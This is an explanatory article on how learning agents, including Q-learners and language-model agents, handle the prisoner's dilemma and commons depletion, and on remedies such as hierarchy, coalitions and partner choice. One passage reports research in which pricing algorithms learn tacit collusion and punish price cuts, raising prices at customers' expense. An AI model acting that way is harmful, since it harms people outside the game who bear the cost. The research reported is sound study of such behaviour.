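# Hierarchy, coalitions and social learning as remedies for the tragedy of the commons among learning agents

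## The prisoner's dilemma, the commons and learning agents

The tragedy of the commons is the ruin of a shared resource by users who each follow their own interest. Fisheries, grazing land, groundwater and irrigation systems are the usual examples. Economists call these common-pool resources, meaning that it is hard to keep anyone out and that whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. Computer scientists also study the problem, because programs that learn by trial and error can deplete a simulated fishery much as people deplete real ones.

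In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) described a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain Hardin put at nearly +1. All the herders share the damage from overgrazing, so each one's part is "only a fraction of −1". Hardin took the scenario from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd.

Suppose ten herders share the pasture, and an extra animal brings its owner 1 but destroys grass worth 2, a loss that all ten bear equally. The owner loses 0.2 and comes out 0.8 ahead, while the group as a whole is down by 1. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1, bears ten losses of 0.2, and ends at −1. One herder can't prevent this alone, and would end at −1.8 by holding back while the other nine each add an animal. The same dilemma arises whenever the grass lost per animal is worth between 1 and 10. Below 1, the extra animal benefits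 the group as a whole, and above 10, the owner's share of the loss exceeds the gain.

### The two-player game

The prisoner's dilemma reduces this conflict to two players with two choices each. In the version in DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and invite each to testify against the other. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both testify, each serves two. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three. Testifying shortens a suspect's sentence by a year whatever the other does, so both testify and serve two years instead of the one they would have served if both had stayed silent.

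According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the game usually goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The prison story came later, from Albert Tucker. Game theorists call silence "cooperate" and testimony "defect", and they usually count points instead of years. The standard values are these, with the row player's points first:

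| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The temptation payoff (T), for defecting against a cooperator, is 5. The reward (R) for mutual cooperation is 3, the punishment (P) for mutual defection is 1, and the sucker's payoff (S) for cooperating alone is 0. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is dominant, meaning better whatever the other player does. Players can see this from their own payoffs alone. Yet they each get 3 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect.

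A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. If both players are defecting, a player who switches to cooperation lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because a player who switches to defection raises their payoff from 3 to 5.

*Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, a survey by Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), separates two motives in these inequalities. Greed (T > R) is the temptation to exploit a cooperator, and fear (P > S) is the worry that someone will exploit you. Among related games, Chicken has only greed and Stag Hunt has only fear. The prisoner's dilemma has both, which is probably why it gets most of the attention. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states the inequalities separately for each agent, so that two agents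 with quite different payoffs can still face a dilemma. That matters for hierarchies, where a leader and a follower rarely earn the same.

Most authors add a second condition, 2R > T + S, which ensures that two players in repeated play earn more by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other. With the standard values, steady cooperation earns each player 3 a round, while turn-taking earns an average of 2.5. If T were 7, turn-taking would earn 3.5, and the pair would do best with one of them defecting in every round.

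In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same players meet repeatedly, and a strategy can depend on earlier rounds. A player can answer a defection with a defection, so cooperation can also be an equilibrium if players value future rounds enough.

### From two players to a pasture

Hardin's ten herders play a larger version of the same game, in which holding back is cooperating and adding an animal is defecting. Games with many players are usually analysed with a Schelling diagram, which *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) describes as a natural generalisation of the payoff matrix. The diagram shows what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting, for each number of other players who cooperate. For the pasture above, the two curves are parallel straight lines, and adding an animal always earns a herder 0.8 more than holding back.

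The diagram also shows the "minimum viable coalition size", which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines as the fewest cooperators who each do better than a defector does when everyone defects. If everyone defects, each herder gets −1. If five herders hold back, the other five herders' animals lower everyone's payoff by 1, so those who hold back also get −1. If six hold back, they each get −0.8, so the minimum is six.

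Researchers use the diagram to check that a complicated simulation contains a dilemma. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) gave language-model agents either a cooperative or a self-interested role in a five-player game, ran episodes of five 400-step trials, and compared the average earnings of the two roles for each number of cooperating co-players. The comparison showed a dilemma in both environments tested.

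The two-player game leaves out a good deal. A commons is only one kind of social dilemma. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) distinguishes public goods dilemmas, in which people must contribute to provide something everyone enjoys, from commons dilemmas, in which people must refrain from using something up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Hardin's pasture fails the strict conditions for a many-player prisoner's dilemma. A few cows do no harm, and once the grass is gone, more cows can do no further damage. Herders are most tempted to graze when others stay away, because the grass is best then. The group's total payoff also peaks well short of full restraint, because an ungrazed pasture feeds nobody, so a rule that kept every herder off the land would be useless even though it would score perfectly on cooperation.

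A payoff matrix also doesn't track how much of the resource is left. A real commons has a stock, the amount present, and a flow, the amount the stock produces for people to take. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation built around this difference. In its fishery scenario, five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to the limit of 100, and a stock below 5 tons never recovers. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, and the catch can continue indefinitely. If each takes 11 tons, the lake starts the next three months at 90, 70 and 30 tons, and the last of these is less than the usual catch of 55. If the agents then take everything that remains, the game ends with a total catch of 195 tons, compared with 600 tons over a year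 at the sustainable rate.

The same example shows why the size of an action matters. A player in the matrix can only cooperate or defect, but taking 40 tons from the lake ruins it much faster than taking 11, even though both are too much.

The number of players also matters. In a two-player game, defecting in response to a defector punishes only that player, but a herder who overgrazes in revenge also harms the herders who did not overgraze. Fatima and colleagues note that cooperation that holds between two players may break down in a large group, partly because each player's influence is harder to notice.

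Cooperating or defecting in a simulated world is rarely a single action. An agent may need a long sequence of moves to harvest sparingly or to drive a rival away, and it has to learn those sequences. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) treats cooperation and defection as learned policies. It proposes using games of this kind to model renewable and non-renewable resources while tracking whether the learned behaviour is sustainable. Researchers then have to decide which policies count as cooperative, and that decision can affect the result.

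### Agents that learn

The players so far have worked out what to do from the payoffs, but a learning agent can start without knowing them. It tries an action, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought high rewards. A rule for choosing an action in each situation is called a policy, and learning means changing the policy based on experience.

The best-known method in this literature is Q-learning. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe an agent that keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every action a in every state s. The entry is an estimate of the long-run reward for taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move the agent corrects one entry:

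Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions b available in that state. The learning rate α sets how far a single experience shifts the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. The term in brackets is the action's value as estimated from this experience, minus the previous estimate.

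In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, one exploratory move can switch a Q-learner from cooperating to defecting. Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, and the state is the pair of moves in the previous round, when both players cooperated. In that state the agent's table holds 20.1 for cooperating and 20 for defecting, so it would normally cooperate. But Q-learners usually explore by occasionally choosing at random, and this time the agent defects. The other player cooperates, and the agent earns 5. Its best entry in the new state is 18, so this round's estimate for defecting is 5 + 0.9 × 18 = 21.2, which is 1.2 above the old entry. The agent adds a tenth of that gap to the entry, raising it to 20.12. That is higher than the entry for cooperating, so the agent will defect by default the next time both players have cooperated.

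The correction can also lower the estimate for defecting. If the other player retaliates often enough to pull that 18 down to 15, the same defection gives evidence of only 18.5, and the estimate falls back to about 19.96, below the entry for cooperating. The outcome depends on whether the table reflects the retaliation before defecting becomes a habit.

Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning's value estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1. Their proof assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, that the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule, and that the agent's environment follows fixed probabilities. A second learner breaks the last assumption. As each agent changes its policy, the other starts to get different results from the same action in the same state, so the guarantee no longer holds. Two Q-learners may settle into mutual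 defection, which is the selfish equilibrium, settle into a better outcome, or never stabilize.

Some agents in this field replace the table with a neural network that estimates the same values. Language-model agents, such as those in GovSim, instead read a description of the rules and past events and decide in words.

### The remedies and how to score them

Hierarchy, coalitions and social learning are three possible remedies for general defection. Hierarchies and coalitions are institutions, which are lasting rules or structures that change what agents may do or what they gain by doing it. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as changing the structure of the dilemma when reciprocity and norms are not enough. Hardin proposed something similar, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and gave taxes and parking meters as examples.

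A hierarchy gives some agents authority, rank or extraction rights that others lack. On the pasture shared by ten herders, a headman can remove the incentive to add animals by fining herders slightly more than 0.8 for each extra one. This does not ensure that the headman also holds back.

A coalition is a group that acts by a common policy towards its members and towards outsiders. Six herders who count each other's losses as their own will not add an extra animal, because it would bring in only 1 and cause them a combined loss of 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. A coalition of five would be indifferent. With six members, the four outsiders still add animals and end at +0.2 each, while the members end at −0.8 each, and any member could gain 0.8 by adding an animal too.

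Social learning means copying the behaviour of others, usually the more successful. It looks less promising than a hierarchy or a coalition, at least on a single pasture. Herders who add an animal there are always 1 better off than those who do not, so copying success spreads overgrazing. Copying helps only if the successful agents a learner sees are cooperators, perhaps because they live among other cooperators.

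Studies judge the success of these remedies by at least three easily confused measures. The rate of cooperation is the share of agents that cooperate or of actions that are cooperative. Total payoff, or social welfare, is the sum of all agents' earnings minus the cost of the institution. The survival rate is the share of simulation runs in which the resource lasts to the final round.

More cooperation can lower total payoff, or welfare, because incentives cost money. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, modelled a population of 50 players who copy one another while an outside institution rewards cooperators or punishes defectors. When each unit the institution spent delivered only 0.7 units of reward, welfare peaked with about half the population cooperating. Raising cooperation further meant paying a larger reward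 to every cooperator, and the waste outgrew the benefit. When each unit spent on punishment took 3 units from a defector, welfare peaked at about 80% cooperation. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, later proved that the welfare-maximising incentive is either zero or close to a target they could calculate, and that it systematically differs from the incentive that secures cooperation at the lowest cost. Both results come from populations in which anyone can meet anyone and there is no resource to deplete, so the percentages should not be applied to a fishery, but an analysis of a fishery should still count the cost of incentives.

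Agents that overharvest equally often can differ widely in how long their shared resource survives. Piatti and colleagues found that agents' harvests exceeded the sustainable level 20% of the time with the small model Llama-3-8B and 21% of the time with Claude 3 Opus. Yet the resource never survived past the first month with Llama-3-8B, while it lasted all twelve months in 46.7% of runs with Claude 3 Opus. This is partly because the measure ignores how large each excess is and covers only the months before the collapse, which for Llama-3-8B means a single month per run.

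These measures also don't show who gets the payoff, which is a serious gap when one of the remedies is a hierarchy. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argued that no single number can track a group with mixed motives. They scored their agents on total reward, on how late in the game the rewards came in (a sign that the stock had lasted), on how rarely agents knocked each other out of play, and on equality, which they computed from the Gini coefficient, a measure economists use for income inequality. A group whose leader takes nearly the whole catch from a healthy lake would score well on the first two measures and terribly on equality.

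## What self-interested learners converge to without institutions

Without institutions, learning agents with no memory of past play mostly end up defecting, as arguments for institutions usually assume. For agents that remember even one round, mutual defection is only one of several stable outcomes. Which one they reach depends on the payoffs, how much they explore and the values they start with.

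### Learners without memory

A Q-learner without memory is always in the same state, so its table has two entries, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Each entry is roughly a running average of the reward from that action. Defecting brings a higher reward whatever the partner does, so its average should end up higher. The partner learns to defect too, and neither can punish the other for defecting because neither remembers what the other did.

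*A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) gives a more general version of this argument. Once both agents have stopped changing their strategies, each faces a fixed environment, where Q-learning finds the best reply to the other agent. When both agents play their best replies to each other, they are in a Nash equilibrium, and for agents without memory the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

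They then showed that the argument can fail. In their model the agents almost never explore, and the learning rate is 1, so each entry in an agent's table is the last payoff it got from that action. Suppose both agents are cooperating, and each last tried defecting when the other was defecting too. Their tables hold 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so they keep cooperating. The 1 is out of date, since defecting now would yield 5, but an agent can discover this only by exploring.

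If one agent tries defecting, both are defecting within a few rounds. They keep defecting until both try cooperating in the same round, because a lone cooperator earns 0. The outcome therefore depends on how often one agent experiments alone and how often both do so at once. Under ε-greedy exploration, each agent picks an action at random with a small fixed probability ε. Experiments by one agent are then far more common than simultaneous ones, so the pair spends nearly all its time defecting.

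Under Boltzmann exploration, an agent tries an action less often the lower its estimated value. The pair leaves mutual cooperation when one agent tries an action that looks worse by R − P, but leaves mutual defection only when both agents simultaneously try an action that looks worse by P − S. Waltman and Kaymak proved that the pair converges to cooperation if R − P is greater than 2(P − S), and to defection if it is smaller. With the standard payoffs, both quantities equal 2, and they proved that the chance of cooperation is then one in three.

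Other simulations ran for 500,000 rounds, with exploration decreasing towards zero. The table shows how many of the 50 runs in each setting ended with both agents cooperating, for a low learning rate (α = 0.05) and the highest possible one (α = 1).

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Boltzmann, α = 0.05 | Boltzmann, α = 1 | ε-greedy, α = 0.05 | ε-greedy, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1, 0 | 48 | 50 | 48 | 0 |
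| 10, 9, 2, 0 | 1 | 49 | 13 | 0 |
| 10, 6, 2, 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 6, 3, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is the standard game with every payoff doubled, and defection was by far the most common result there. The first row is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the payoff for mutual cooperation is nine times that for mutual defection, and defecting against a cooperator adds only 1 more. Even ε-greedy agents nearly always cooperated in that game if they learned slowly, probably because a slow learner does not give up on cooperation after one bad round.

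A dilemma can also be too weak for learners to notice. Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, had five memoryless Q-learners decide whether to pay 1 into a common fund. Each contribution returned 0.9 to every member, including the contributor, so contributing always lost an agent 0.1. With a high learning rate and little weight on the future, the agents still contributed 85% of the time. An agent that had learned the exact difference would contribute only about 45% of the time at that level of exploration. But the other four members' choices could change its payoff by as much as 3.6, which easily hides a loss of 0.1. This confusion is much less likely on the pasture with ten herders, where the private gain from an extra animal is 0.8 and the other nine herders can change a herder's payoff by only 1.8.

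Fixed neighbours don't prevent widespread defection among such learners either. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) found mostly defection on a fully occupied grid, though cooperation never vanished.

### What repetition makes possible

Agents that remember past rounds can retaliate against defectors, which can make cooperation the selfish choice. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability δ. For a Q-learner, the discount factor γ plays the same role. The harshest threat is permanent retaliation, as in the strategy called grim trigger, where an agent cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever.

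Two players who follow grim trigger earn R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − δ). A player who defects earns T once and P in each round after that. Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At exactly 0.5, cooperating and defecting both bring an expected total of 6.

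Tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A player facing it can defect once and then cooperate while being punished, earning T and then S instead of R twice. Cooperating both times is at least as good if R + δR ≥ T + δS, so δ has to be at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 with the standard payoffs. At δ = 0.6, steady cooperation against tit-for-tat earns 7.5 and permanent defection earns 6.5, but alternating between defecting and cooperating earns about 7.8.

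Even above 2/3, a player may not want to carry out the threat. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Cooperation* that two tit-for-tat players generally do not form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every threat is worth carrying out when the time comes. After a single defection they would take turns exploiting each other, and the player due to retaliate would do better to cooperate instead.

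A third strategy, Pavlov or "win-stay, lose-shift", cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Two Pavlov players recover from an accidental defection after one round of mutual defection. That single round is also the only punishment for deliberate defection, and it is weak. A player who defects earns T and then P instead of R twice, so cooperation lasts only if δ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P). With the standard payoffs that ratio is 1, and δ is always below 1, so Pavlov can't sustain cooperation in the standard game. Pavlov is nonetheless the cooperative strategy that Q-learners tend to find.

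All these cases fall under a general result called the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can sustain any average payoffs that the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than they could secure alone. In the standard game, a player can secure 1 by always defecting, so an equilibrium can give both players an average of 3. In another equilibrium, one player always cooperates and the other defects every second round. The cooperator averages 1.5 and the other player averages 4, but the cooperator accepts this because the alternative is 1.

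However, the folk theorem does not predict cooperation, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium no matter how patient the players are. The best reply to someone who always defects is to defect. The theorem also requires that the game have no known last round. If both players know when the game ends, they will defect in the last round regardless of what happened earlier, so the threat of later defection can't deter them from defecting in the round before. The same reasoning then applies to every earlier round.

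So players with a long enough horizon face an equilibrium selection problem. Suppose a player must choose between grim trigger and permanent defection without knowing which the partner will choose. At δ = 0.6, grim trigger earns 1 more than defecting if the partner also plays it and 1 less if the partner defects, so it is worth playing only if the partner is more than 50% likely to play it too. At δ = 0.75, the possible gain rises to 4 while the possible loss stays at 1, so the partner needs to be only more than 20% likely to play it. Defecting can therefore have the higher expected payoff even when cooperation is an equilibrium. As Kasberger and colleagues put it, how players actually behave becomes "an empirical exercise".

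### Q-learners that remember

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, paired Q-learners with either a fixed tit-for-tat player or another Q-learner. They varied how many past rounds an agent could see, how long it explored, and whether its memory was a table or a recurrent neural network, which can in theory retain information from arbitrarily far back.

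Every learner came to play optimally against tit-for-tat, which doesn't always mean cooperating. With the standard payoffs, the best reply is to cooperate if the discount factor γ is above 2/3, to alternate between defecting and cooperating if γ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to defect throughout if γ is lower. But tit-for-tat never changes, and Q-learning works reliably in that kind of environment.

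All the learners had trouble against each other, because the partner kept changing and did not start with a policy designed to encourage cooperation. The agents that did best had longer histories, tables instead of networks, and longer periods of exploration. According to Waltman and Kaymak, the agents with no memory always learned to defect. The experiments therefore only partly support the usual premise, because the difficulty varied with features that a designer controls.

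The strongest theoretical result on the other side is in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023), which proves that Q-learners with a memory of one round can move from always defecting to playing Pavlov. The proof covers self-play, in which both players use the same Q-table.

An example shows how it works. Lower the temptation payoff from 5 to 4, so that Pavlov needs a γ above only 0.5, and set γ at 0.8. Suppose the shared table starts with these entries, and that it also favours defecting after any round in which the players made different moves:

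| Previous round | Entry for cooperating | Entry for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 8 | 9 |
| Both cooperated | 12 | 13 |

The players begin by defecting. Permanent mutual defection is worth only 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so their estimate of 9 for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 5. Once it drops below 8, their estimate for cooperating, both players switch to cooperating after mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so for a while they alternate between the two. While they alternate, defecting after mutual cooperation is worth only 9.4, so their estimate of 13 for it falls towards that value. Once it drops below 12, they start cooperating after mutual cooperation as well. Permanent cooperation is worth 15, so the estimate of 12 for cooperating rises, and they have no further reason to change.

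The sequence depends on optimistic starting values. If the 8 had been a 4, the players would never have stopped defecting, and if the 12 had been a 9, they would have kept alternating. The exploration rate and the learning rate also have to be small. Bertrand and colleagues tested combinations of the two with 100 runs each and found no cooperation when the players explored 20% of the time. They saw the same path to Pavlov when they replaced the table with neural networks that had been trained against a player that moved at random.

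The proof's most restrictive assumption is self-play, in which both players share a Q-table and so switch actions in the same round. With separate tables, one agent would usually try cooperating before the other and earn 0 that round. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs this assumption, but they cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time. The proof also assumes payoffs for which Pavlov is stable, which rules out the standard values of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

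Kasberger and colleagues tested separate learners in a wider range of games and compared them with people playing the same games. They fixed T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and combined three values of R (32, 40 and 48) with four discount factors (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95). The grim-trigger threshold for the discount factor is 0.72 when R is 32, 0.4 when it is 40 and 0.08 when it is 48, so cooperation can be an equilibrium in eleven of the twelve games.

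With the baseline settings, the Q-learners cooperated less than people in all twelve games, and significantly less in eight. They never cooperated when both R and the discount factor were low, whereas people sometimes did. More exploration narrowed the gap, and when both R and the discount factor were very high, the more exploratory algorithms cooperated more than people. This is the best evidence here for the pessimistic premise, but it shows only a tendency, because the same algorithm cooperates often in some games and never in others.

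When people cooperated, they mostly used tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The algorithms used tit-for-tat, Pavlov, and a strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected. Two agents using that last strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so a cooperation rate of 50% can mean that half the pairs cooperate or that every pair cooperates half the time. The players in Bertrand and colleagues' proof pass through the same strategy on the way to Pavlov, and separate learners sometimes seem to get stuck there. When Kasberger and colleagues kept changing the algorithms' partners within a larger group, this strategy disappeared and grim trigger became common.

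### Learners that allow for their partner's learning

An ordinary Q-learner treats its partner as part of the environment. It can learn that defection brings retaliation, but it ignores how its own behaviour affects what the partner learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster et al., 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that takes this effect into account.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ the first agent's expected return. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change the partner will make in its next learning step. That change depends on θ₁ because the partner learns from how the first agent treats it. If the first agent answers defection with defection, the partner finds defection less rewarding and moves towards cooperation, which benefits the first agent.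 Even a purely selfish learner therefore benefits from reciprocity if it looks one learning step ahead.

Two LOLA agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma learn to play tit-for-tat, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts. Foerster and colleagues concluded that looking ahead to the partner's learning step was crucial to this result. They changed only the learning rule, without adding a leader, coalition or sanction.

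However, a LOLA agent needs its partner's policy parameters, or at least a good estimate of them. It also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in turn. LOLA can also push agents away from outcomes that would otherwise be stable. *LOQA* (2024) lists several successors that try to fix these problems, including COLA, which addresses the false assumption about the partner, and SOS, which combines LOLA with a more stable rule that has strong convergence guarantees.

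LOLA's advantage also seems to depend on the task. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) tested it on a problem in which agents benefit from help they do not observe. LOLA could solve the task, but overall it performed about as well as ordinary policy-gradient learning, which adjusts a policy directly towards higher reward, and was about as stable. A simpler correction worked more reliably and did not need access to the other agent's policy, although it required an assumption about how the rewards divide into parts.

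Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got a similar effect without hard-coding a model of how the partner learns. They trained sequence models, the type of network behind language models, against a varied set of co-players. Because an agent did not know whom it would face, it learned to work out its co-player's behaviour during the game and adapt to it. This made it open to extortion, because a co-player could behave so that the agent's best response was to accept an unequal deal. When two such agents met, each had reason to extort the other, and the mutual pressure led both to cooperate. The method still needs someone to arrange a varied set of co-players for training.

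Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, address why anyone would deploy a learner of this kind by treating the choice of learning algorithm as a game between the people who deploy the agents. They propose learners that follow an agreed plan for maximising total welfare and punish a counterpart when they detect it departing from the plan. If the punishment works, no one gains by switching to a more selfish algorithm. The people who deploy the agents still have to agree on what counts as total welfare, so some of the original conflict moves from the agents to them.

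### Choosing and dropping partners

In most of the pairs considered so far, neither agent could leave. An agent that can leave has a way to punish its partner with little loss to itself. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, let agents choose whom to play with while training each purely for its own reward. The agents learned to retaliate against defectors and cooperate with others. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) cites later work with Q-learners in a changing environment that confirmed the benefit of partner selection. It attributes the effect to reputation: agents can see how potential partners behaved before, so a good record attracts better partners.

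Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, in *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, asked what rule agents would learn for dropping partners. They simulated 1,000 agents with about 30 neighbours each. At each step, either one agent could copy a neighbour's move in the game, favouring neighbours who earned more, or two linked agents decided whether to stay together. If either wanted to leave, one of the two got a random new partner. The agents used Q-learning only to decide whether to stay or leave.

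Over 90% of the agents soon learned to keep cooperators and drop defectors, a rule known as Out-for-Tat. When agents reconsidered their links often enough relative to how often they copied each other's moves, the whole population ended up cooperating, even with payoffs that made defection very tempting. When they reconsidered too rarely, defection spread first. Agents that left a defector then usually met another one, and some went back to keeping whatever partners they had. Cooperation also spread more slowly when agents had more neighbours, because cutting all their links to defectors took longer.

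Agents in this model decided whether to cooperate by imitation, so it can't show that individual learners would choose cooperation. Ren and Zeng (2024), in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had agents on a grid learn both whom to play with and whether to cooperate. Each agent used one neural network to choose which of its four neighbours to play with and another to choose a single move, cooperate or defect, to use with all of them. The agents came to prefer cooperative neighbours and formed clusters, and a longer memory helped. During training, however, each agent also compared its results with the average payoff of the opposite move across the population. This is a form of social learning, so the result can't be attributed to individual learning alone.

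Partner choice helps less in a commons than in a series of two-player games. A herder can refuse to trade or work with a neighbour who overgrazes, but the neighbour's animals still eat the same grass. Dropping a partner protects the resource only if it also cuts off the partner's access, which is hard on a commons.

### When cooperation harms other people

In markets, regulators worry that learners will cooperate too much. Two competing sellers face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put Q-learning sellers into a standard model of repeated price competition. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it temporarily, then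 gradually returned to high prices. The pattern held with different numbers of sellers, unequal costs or demand, and added uncertainty.

There is also evidence from real markets. Assad and co-authors, cited by Bertrand and colleagues, studied petrol stations in Germany, where algorithmic pricing spread after 2017, and found that profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted it. That fits collusion better than the simpler explanation that the software helps each station set better prices, which should have raised a lone adopter's margin as well.

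When two petrol stations collude, their customers are not players in the game, so the payoffs do not include the customers' losses. The collusion is therefore a complete success when measured by the cooperation rate or the players' total earnings.

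## What theory says hierarchy, coalitions and contracts can change

Repetition makes cooperation possible between patient players, but it doesn't rule out mutual defection, and it works badly in large groups. Institutions can more directly make cooperation in each player's own interest. Some change the payoffs. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, for example, any fine above 2 for defecting makes cooperation the better move whatever the other player does. Others have a third party or the group as a whole decide for the members. Still others make promises binding, so that players who agree to cooperate can't profit by breaking the agreement.

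Some familiar arrangements do none of these things. Players may talk before the game without committing themselves, one player may commit to a move before the others choose, or an outsider may recommend a move to each player. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, points out that defecting remains the dominant action in all these cases. So a leader who only sets an example or gives advice can't resolve a prisoner's dilemma.

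### Who pays for the punishment

Members of a group can punish defectors without a leader. *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups* (Hooper, Kaplan and Boone, 2010) models when this succeeds. Each member can give up 1 unit to produce 2 units of benefit, which the whole group shares equally. In a group of three or more, a member's share of the benefit from their own contribution is less than 1 unit, so self-interest alone gives them no reason to contribute. After each round the group plays again with probability 0.9, so a game lasts ten rounds on average.

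Suppose one member of a group of five is a "mutual monitor", who always contributes, spends 0.05 a round checking each of the others, and spends 0.15 to take 1.5 from anyone who defects. The other four are "reluctant cooperators", who defect until someone punishes them and contribute from then on. In the first round, the monitor loses 0.6 on its contribution and 0.8 on checking and punishing the four defectors, for a total of 1.4. After that everyone contributes, and the monitor nets 0.8 a round. The group can expect nine more rounds, which would bring the monitor 7.2, more than it lost in the first. But the monitor has to spend more on checking in a larger group, and in a group of more than 13 a lone monitor loses overall.

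Even when monitoring raises a member's payoff, leaving it to someone else raises it more. The other four members net 1 a round after the first round because they do none of the checking. This is second-order free-riding, which means benefiting from sanctions without helping to provide them. If members who always contribute but never punish replace the monitors, defectors no longer face sanctions, and defection returns.

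Hooper and colleagues found that monitors, reluctant cooperators and members who contribute without punishing can coexist in groups of three. In groups of five, only monitors and reluctant cooperators remain. As groups grow further, monitors dwindle towards zero and defection takes over. This happens at smaller group sizes if checking and punishing are more of a burden. Hooper and colleagues mention several possible remedies, such as punishing members who fail to punish, or refusing to help free-riders in other matters, which places no burden on the punisher. Researchers have also used population models to study common funds that pay for punishment in advance.

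### A paid supervisor

Hooper and colleagues then add a leader, who monitors every member and punishes anyone who doesn't contribute. In return, the leader takes a share of what the group produces, the leader's tax, and also punishes anyone who doesn't pay it. If all n members contribute and pay, the earnings per round are:

each member: (1 − t)b − c

the leader: n(tb − m)

Here t is the tax rate, b the benefit from one contribution, c its cost, and m the cost of monitoring one member. Members earn 0 when everyone defects, so they gain from having a leader if t is below 1 − c/b. The leader gains if t is above m/b. With the numbers used so far, any tax between 2.5% and 50% satisfies both conditions. If members refuse to contribute or pay until the leader punishes them, the range shrinks to between about 4% and 33%. If b is no greater than c + m, no tax works, because cooperation doesn't produce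 enough to cover the monitoring.

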